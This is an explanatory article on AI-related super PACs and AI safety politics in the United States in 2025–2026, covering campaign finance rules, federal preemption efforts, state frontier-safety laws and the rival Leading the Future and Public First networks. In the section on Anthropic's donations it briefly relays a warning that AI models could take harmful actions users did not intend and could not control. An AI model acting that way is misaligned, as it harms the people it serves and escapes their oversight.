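# AI super PACs and AI safety politics in the United States, 2025–2026

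## What is a super PAC, and how did US policy turn against regulating AI in 2025?

AI super PACs are political committees that spent money in the 2026 US elections to influence how government regulates artificial intelligence. Their funds come mostly from AI companies, investors in those companies, and people worried about AI's risks. The first large one, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing and favors light regulation. A rival network, Public First, which has taken money from the AI company Anthropic, backs candidates who want stronger rules. The two sides are fighting largely over state law. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of the most capable AI systems. Over that year, the federal government went from lightly supervising AI developers to trying to stop the states from regulating them.

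### What a super PAC may do

Candidates for Congress raise money under tight limits. In 2025 and 2026, one person could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes filings on money in federal elections. The primary, in which a party's voters choose their candidate, counts separately from the general election in November, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 in total, as the law firm Covington explained in *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Corporations are barred from giving to candidates.

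Individuals, corporations, unions and other committees may give a super PAC any amount, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may not contribute. In return for unlimited contributions, a super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties and has to make "independent expenditures". The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines one as paying for a message that openly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, without consulting any candidate or party about it.

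To decide whether an ad is independent, the FEC looks at who paid for it, what was in it, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. If a candidate asked for the ad, or discussed the campaign's plans with the people who made it, the ad counts as a contribution to the campaign. It can also count as one if a shared consultant or former campaign employee worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and passes on inside information. But anyone may make an ad from a candidate's website, speeches and press releases. A candidate may also answer a group's questions about policy, as long as nobody discusses what the campaign needs. A committee can therefore ask every candidate in a race for their position on AI law, and then spend a million dollars supporting the one whose answer it prefers.

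On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 to remove the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). The ruling applies only to parties, so super PACs still may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

Super PACs exist because of two court decisions made about nine weeks apart in 2010. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a hostile film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand just before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from spending on that kind of message. On 21 January 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The Court rejected the argument that corporate wealth distorts public debate and held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the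 appearance of corruption", as quoted in the FEC's summary of the case. It left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules.

The second case extended that premise to contributions. SpeechNow.org wanted to pool individuals' money for independent ads, but the law capped each person's contribution at $5,000. On 26 March 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a contribution to a group that does nothing else. The court struck down the cap, although the group still had to register and report, as the FEC recounts. A lower court had earlier seen the matter differently, reasoning that "nominally independent" groups were well placed to sell access to politicians and that rich donors would hide behind committees with misleading names. Federal law requires an ad's disclaimer to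 identify the committee that paid for it, but a committee can call itself nearly anything, so viewers may not be able to tell who funded the ad.

A super PAC must name its donors in its filings. It must also report its independent expenditures, both in its regular filings and, when the rules require, within 24 or 48 hours. But a donor who wants privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, and the nonprofit can give to the super PAC. The super PAC's report then names only the nonprofit, as USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* also cautions that the filings may not show the original source of the money. This practice is common in both parties. According to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026), the four main super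 PACs in the fight for Congress took $197.7 million from their own affiliated nonprofits between January 2025 and June 2026.

Besides keeping its donors secret, a 501(c)(4) can lobby for legislation as much as it likes. The IRS, the federal tax agency, also lets it take part in election campaigns, provided that this is not its primary activity. A political network that wants to change both the law and who gets elected will usually want both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4).

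| | Candidate's campaign | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one person may give (2025–2026) | $3,500 per election | No limit | No limit |
| Corporate money | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public list of donors | Yes | Yes, though a donor may be a nonprofit | Generally no |
| May give to candidates | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Limit on election work | None | Must be independent of candidates | May not be its main activity |

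These rules cover federal races. Races for state office follow each state's own campaign finance law, so a group that wants to spend on a legislative race in New York or California often sets up a separate committee and files with that state's regulator.

Money can also go further in a primary than in a general election. Most seats in the House of Representatives are safe for one party, so that party's primary usually decides who takes office, and far fewer people vote in it. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party, as most do in November, and in a crowded field a third of the vote may be enough to win. In a hypothetical district where 60,000 people vote in the primary and 250,000 in the general election, $1 million comes to about $17 per voter in the primary and $4 in the general election. That money buys attention, which may not turn into votes, but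 the difference explains why a group with one narrow interest and a lot of money would look at primaries first.

### Washington changes sides

Before 2025, the federal government's main instrument on AI safety was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A president can issue or cancel an executive order alone, including one signed by a predecessor. Among other things, the order required developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a threshold that also appears in the state bills.

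President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked by the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to find and undo agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of this policy, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The plan, published in July 2025, recommended, among other things, that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules.

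By then Congress had tried something much stronger. On 11 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the year's big tax and spending bill. The text, which Tech Policy Press reproduces, barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. This was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but it was unusual because it set no federal rule to replace the state ones. The committee later narrowed the wording slightly, to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce, in the version DLA Piper, a law firm, quotes, and exempted laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

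Supporters of the moratorium pointed to the number of state and local AI bills, about 1,000 enacted or pending according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that he found it very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents answered that Congress had produced no rules of its own, so a ban on state law would leave no rules at all. According to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, led by Maria Cantwell, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

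The Senate version of the ban would have denied federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that kept regulating AI. Cantwell said $42 billion in broadband money was at stake. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated a softer version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses. Critics pointed out that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Blackburn dropped the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. The amendment passed 99–1 after four in the morning on 1 July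 2025.

That vote is weaker evidence of overwhelming Senate opposition to preemption than people often take it to be. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that Cruz voted to strip out his own proposal once the deal was dead, and that he thought it could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and welcomed the result, said the moratorium had looked capable of surviving just hours earlier. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the larger bill. So the 99 votes reflected the overnight collapse of a deal, and a ban with different exemptions might well have won a majority. Leading the Future launched the following month. House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill that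 autumn, but gave up in early December.

The White House then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which the Federal Register (2025) printed five days later. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order goes at the states by other routes:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional interference with interstate commerce.
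- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
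- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The draft law was to leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, along with "other topics as shall be determined". The safety of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, is not among the named exceptions. The only state law the order cites as an example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. All of this depended on later steps by courts, agencies and Congress, and every state AI law remained in force on the day of the signing.

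### Why the states mattered, and what their bills required

The federal government had cancelled its own AI safety requirements but failed to block those of the states, so binding rules for frontier developers could come only from state legislatures. A few dozen votes in California or New York could set terms for the whole industry, because developers can hardly avoid doing business in either state and have little reason to write a separate safety plan for the rest of the country. This made the individual legislators who wrote such bills unusually important.

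The first of these bills to get far was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down fully. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill's most important rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom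 vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous, and that this approach could give the public a false sense of security.

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. SB 53 drops the shutdown requirement,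 the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. It lets companies decide for themselves whether a model is too risky to release, a decision the state could have made under SB 1047, but they must do so publicly and are accountable for departing from their own frameworks.

New York similarly softened a single bill, the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages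 would give for a $100 million model.

Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill for six months. She signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes in its next session. The changes replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. They removed the ban on release, moved the threshold to $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But they kept New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

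| | SB 1047 (California) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | $100 million spent on training frontier models | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
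| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Amended by agreement | In force January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |

These laws are modest. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company to which the main duties apply. Start-ups fall below the revenue threshold, and New York rewrote its law to match California's, so the usual complaint about a patchwork that crushes start-ups fits these laws badly. A defender of preemption can fairly reply that the two states' agreement in 2025 does not bind the other 48 or stop either state from going further. Narrowing the laws to disclosure also did not put them beyond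 the federal government's reach. The laws that the December order directed the Commerce Department to identify included any that compel AI developers "to disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly require disclosure and reporting. By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores was running for Congress, and Leading the Future had already announced that it would spend money to defeat him.

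## Who founded the super PACs that oppose state AI rules, and what was their plan?

Leading the Future began work in August 2025, about six weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The people behind it had ties to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and cryptocurrency. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reports that both companies had supported the moratorium. Leading the Future is the largest of the light-regulation groups, which also include the committees Meta funds, mostly for state races.

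### The founders and their stated aims

Two political consultants run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, founded the campaign firm Targeted Victory and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on.

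Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, helped start Leading the Future, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026). Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also names Lehane as one of the people who advised on setting it up. People in AI policy also believe that he picked Vlasto, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. The evidence that he did is thin, but his role as an adviser is better established. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* describes Brockman's support as personal and denies that the company directs the group.

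The group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It planned to support candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. It would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and California's was about to pass SB 53.

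The launch statement did not call for federal law to override state AI rules. Moffatt and Vlasto were more direct with the *Wall Street Journal*, complaining of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". By October, when the group announced a nonprofit arm, its organisers were openly asking for federal rules in place of state ones (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

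### The case for one national rulebook

The argument is that differing state AI rules burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that complying with one state's rules costs a company $200,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, and that ten states write rules different enough to need separate work, for a total of $2 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up that spends $4 million a year would lose half its budget. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this case from a libertarian position. It argues that people who want state rules in order to rein in Big Tech should ask why Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, is calling for regulation. On this view, having many different state laws protects big companies from competitors that can't afford to comply.

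State AI laws also raise a democratic objection, because a law passed in California can in practice govern a product used in Ohio, whose voters don't elect California's legislators. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer told Congress that some states have far more influence on national markets than others, and that almost 50 AI-related bills were pending in California alone. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would handicap American companies just as the race with China was beginning. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, gave the same reason for backing Leading the Future, saying that with the wrong policies the country risked giving up the future of AI, along with its economic strength and national security.

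The case for federal regulation is perhaps strongest for the catastrophic risks that frontier safety bills address, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers every state, whichever one regulates its developer. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* criticises Illinois's SB 315, which would require outside audits of AI developers. It argues that nobody has yet agreed on how to evaluate these systems, so auditors would reach inconsistent or even meaningless results. It also quotes the bill's lead sponsor in the Illinois House, Democrat Daniel Didech, who told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best.

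All this is a good argument for a federal safety law, but a weaker one for blocking state laws before a federal law exists, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Didech evidently thought a state law was better than waiting, since he sponsored one. A supporter of preemption can answer that state laws, once in force, shape the industry in ways that Congress can't easily undo later. The merits of preemption therefore depend largely on what the federal law would contain and whether Congress would write it before or after state laws were blocked. In its launch statement, Leading the Future promised a "clear, high-level policy agenda" but listed no safety rules it would accept.

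### The parts of the network and its donors

| Organisation | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects the large gifts and passes money to the others |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Spends in races involving Democrats |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Spends in support of Republicans |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favour data centres; began advertising in mid-October 2026 |
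| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Runs ads and campaigns on AI policy; need not name its donors |

The lead committee, Leading the Future, largely raises money and passes it to other groups. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists $50.1 million in contributions and no spending on ads for or against candidates. The committee paid about $540,000 for consultants, lawyers, polling and other running costs. It gave $500,000 to Build American AI in October and $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission in December. It gave Think Big and American Mission another $10 million each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

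This arrangement is useful in primaries because the ads don't tell voters that the same donors are also helping the other party. A Democrat in New York sees the name Think Big in an ad's disclaimer, and a Republican in Texas sees American Mission.

A person familiar with the plans told Axios that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026. The lead committee's $500,000 would have covered at most 5% of that, and the rest had to come from later transfers or undisclosed donors.

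Four people supplied nearly all the money that Leading the Future's lead committee has reported, although the group introduced itself as a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on 22 August 2025, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings. Of the $75.1 million in contributions to the lead committee, $25 million therefore came from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans together. The AI search company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000.

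The backers named at the launch also included the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Conway gave $500,000 to the network in October 2025, though not to the lead committee. The filings do not list Lonsdale among the lead committee's donors for 2025. He may have given to the nonprofit instead.

### Why it backed both parties, and why the White House minded

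The group had practical reasons to want allies among Democrats. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats, so a preemption law would normally need at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus. Democrats also controlled the legislatures of New York, California and Illinois, so anyone who wanted fewer AI bills from those states had to influence Democratic politicians, often in primaries.

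The Trump administration saw this as disloyal. The group had launched without consulting the White House, and officials feared its money would help Democrats win back seats in Congress, according to *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC*. A White House official told NBC News that no group run by "Schumer acolytes", evidently a reference to Vlasto, would have the president's blessing, and that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

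The two sides largely agreed on policy, and their dispute was about party loyalty. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Leading the Future's position would mostly match that of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC backing Trump, as much as they gave to Leading the Future. In March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, announced a rival $100 million campaign for the president's AI agenda, which Sacks endorsed. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* later found that the campaign had produced little beyond a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that flopped.

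Leading the Future's spending gave the White House little cause for alarm. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Money spent in a Democratic primary mostly affects which Democrat wins the nomination. To help Democrats take control of Congress, the group would have had to support them in competitive general elections. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, shortly before election day, such races had received only 5 per cent of the direct spending by the AI networks on both sides.

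### The model: Fairshake in 2024

Crypto companies and their allies spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, most of it through Fairshake and its affiliates, according to Molly White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. White is an independent researcher who runs the Citation Needed tracker and criticizes both the crypto and AI industries. The main corporate donors were the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments firm Ripple. Sledge describes the method as building up a huge reserve, using it to punish candidates who wanted regulation the industry opposed, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

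Fairshake's first major target was Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House. It spent $10 million against her in California's 2024 Senate primary, which she lost to Adam Schiff. That autumn it spent $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, a leading crypto sceptic and the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. The ads did not mention crypto. A former Coinbase employee told the journalist Charles Duhigg that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining the technology to voters, and that its purpose was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024).

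Neither result proves that the money was decisive. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the day Brown lost, so a Democrat would have struggled there even without Fairshake's spending. But even without proof, other senators could imagine the same happening to them, because they had seen Brown, who chaired the committee that oversees crypto, lose his seat after a $40 million campaign against him.

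Fairshake also supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. At little risk, this earned it the goodwill of future members of Congress and a long list of victories that made it look powerful. White credits the industry's spending with helping to elect at least six new pro-crypto senators and more than a dozen members of the House.

Congress then gave the crypto industry much of what it wanted. In July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value. Moreno voted for it and later helped write the draft of the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, that passed the Banking Committee. Election spending was only one of several reasons the industry succeeded. White reports that many crypto and AI companies enriched Trump personally by more than $1 billion through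 deals tied to his crypto ventures, which gave him his own reasons to favor the industry.

The two networks share people and a donor as well as a method. Vlasto works for both. Lehane sits on Coinbase's board and helped set up Fairshake. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to Fairshake in 2024. In 2026 White found seven races in which the Republican arms of both networks had spent money, and they backed the same candidate in all seven. She doubts this is a coincidence. The networks could legally have planned it together, because the independence rule does not stop two super PACs from consulting each other. They might also have made the same choices separately, given their shared donor and adviser.

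### How the threat is supposed to work

A super PAC can influence legislators without spending money on them. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill expects to gain something, such as progress on a cause they believe in, press coverage or voters' gratitude. Sponsoring the bill makes sense if that gain is greater than the chance that a hostile super PAC will target them, multiplied by the damage an attack would do. The super PAC can increase the damage by spending heavily on each attack, and it can raise legislators' estimates of the chance by convincing them that any of them might be next.

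A super PAC's budget limits how many allies it can support and how many opponents it can attack. A $100 million fund that spends $10 million on each attack can afford at most ten, even if it supports no allies and pays no staff. Suppose that an attack lowers a legislator's chance of winning the next election by 30 percentage points, and that the legislator would give up 5 points to sponsor the bill. The threat then works only if the legislator thinks the chance of being attacked is above 5 in 30, or one in six. Ten attacks spread evenly over 60 legislators give each a one-in-six chance of being attacked. If 200 legislators sponsored such bills, each would face a one-in-twenty chance and an expected loss of 1.5 points, which is less than the 5 they would accept, so all 200 should go ahead.

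Very few legislators write frontier safety bills, and those who do know that they stand out. If there were only 20 of them, ten attacks would give each a one-in-two chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 15 points, three times what the bill is worth to them. Ten attacks spread at random across the 535 voting members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators would frighten almost nobody. The threat is therefore strongest against a lone sponsor, and the risk to each sponsor falls as colleagues sign on and rises as they drop out.

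The super PAC could pay for more than ten attacks. Donors can refill the fund, as Andreessen and Horowitz did in February 2026. State legislative races also cost much less than congressional races. At $500,000 per attack, $100 million would pay for 200. Legislators have to guess how much money the fund will have and how much each attack will cost, and their uncertainty helps the super PAC.

Money also stops being a deterrent once it is spent. Leading the Future had $31.5 million on hand at the end of June 2026, enough for three more attacks at $10 million each. For the donors, the ideal result would be one well-publicized early attack and a large remaining balance that they never had to use.

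The network's spending looks a lot like deterrence. In the 50 races Citation Needed counted, all the money the network spent on attacks, $8.2 million, went against one candidate, Alex Bores. Leading the Future does not describe its plan as deterrence. On its website, the group says it finds and supports "pro-AI candidates", and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That description fits the spending on the other 49 races well enough, but the attack on Bores is harder to explain that way. He was running for one of 435 seats in the House, where a new member has little power to block a preemption law. Spending $8.2 million to keep him out made sense mainly if other legislators noticed that the target was the co-author of the RAISE Act.

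The calculation also assumes that an attack hurts the candidate. Bores was far from the front of a crowded field when Leading the Future chose him, and becoming the first target of a $100 million campaign helped him, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. For a little-known candidate, the attention may at first help more than the attack ads hurt. The super PAC then has to spend enough to defeat the candidate despite the publicity, or other legislators will conclude that C is smaller than they had feared.

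Fairshake had another advantage in 2024 because crypto's critics had no super PAC of comparable size. Sponsoring a bill is less risky for a legislator who expects $10 million in hostile ads if they also expect several million dollars in friendly ones. A rival fund could reduce that risk for every potential sponsor at once, provided they believed it would defend them. Within months of Leading the Future's launch, people who wanted stronger AI rules were raising money for such a fund.

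## Who founded the super PACs that support AI safety rules?

Two former members of Congress founded Public First in November 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) identifies them as Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. The group pledged $50 million to support candidates of either party who want AI regulation, NOTUS reported. That was half of what Leading the Future had announced. Public First became the largest of the pro-safeguards groups, which back candidates who favor stronger AI rules. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI.

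### A nonprofit and three super PACs

| Organisation | Legal form | Role | Spending on federal races by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Campaigns on AI policy and passes money to the super PACs; need not name its donors | – |
| Public First | Super PAC | Raises money from named donors and passes it on | None |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Supports Democrats; Carson leads it | $18.5 million |
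| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Supports Republicans; Stewart leads it | $7.9 million |

The separate committees for each party resemble Leading the Future's, but the money mostly flows in the opposite direction, from the nonprofit to the super PACs. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It supplied $7.9 million of the Republican committee's $8.4 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Voters therefore can't find out who originally gave most of the money behind these ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls this ironic, since Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue.

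Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million, about four fifths of its total, on one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. In all its other races, the network spent $7.9 million to help Republicans and $3.5 million to help Democrats, so it did seek allies in both parties.

Carson has described the network as protection for legislators, and those who believe him have less reason to fear Leading the Future. When Public First Action announced in 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

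The network might also help its cause just by creating a public fight over AI. The blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that two large super PACs on opposite sides of an issue make a good story, which gets more people thinking about AI. The more voters care about an issue, the more politicians have to follow voters rather than donors on it. Since most voters want AI regulated, the side with less money could gain from the publicity. Public First Action seems to have had a similar aim. It asked candidates to make their positions on AI clear and wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

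### What it wants from candidates

Public First Action wants AI companies to tell the public more about their most capable models and how they manage the risks. It supports export controls meant to keep the most advanced AI chips from rivals such as China, and targeted rules against the most urgent dangers, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preempting state AI laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

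The two networks' stated positions are closer than their ads suggest. According to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some guardrails and agree on issues such as protecting children online. Both also say they want a federal law, but they disagree about what it should require and whether states should lose their powers before Congress passes it. Support for "a national AI standard" could therefore mean support for either network's position.

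It is hard to check what Public First's candidates have promised. Two of the first people it supported, Colin Allred and Alexandra Mealer in Texas, had almost no public record on AI. A representative told Transformer that both had expressed "strong views" in private, but voters could not know what those views were or hold either candidate to them later.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. It argued that AI was improving so fast that decisions made in the next few years would affect nearly every part of public life. It warned that people could misuse the models for cyberattacks or weapons, and that the models could take harmful actions that users did not intend and could not control. The company cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It also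 wrote that few organised groups were helping people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". This was clearly a reference to Leading the Future, which Anthropic did not name.

Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. In announcing the donation, Anthropic (2026) cited its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company had released the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. Based on this and the general pace of progress, it concluded that requiring companies to disclose their risks was no longer enough. It said governments should be able to verify developers' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and "slow or block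 the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also said developers should have to test dangerous models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation.

This goes well beyond SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and is closer to the bans on release in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. These are Anthropic's own proposals, though. The announcement describes the gift as a way to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate" and does not say that Public First Action must campaign for the proposals.

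Anthropic restricted how both gifts could be used. The July announcement says the money is only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. The February announcement did not mention a restriction, but Transformer reported before the second gift that Anthropic had barred the use of its money in federal elections. It is therefore slightly wrong to say that Anthropic itself pays for the network's campaign ads, though its gifts may free up other money for them.

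### The researchers who gave their own money

According to its filing with the Federal Election Commission, the Public First super PAC raised $3.41 million between April and June 2026, all but $250 from eight people at AI companies. Six of them worked at Anthropic and gave a total of $3.15 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million in May. Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff, gave $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), gave $400,000. A software engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000.

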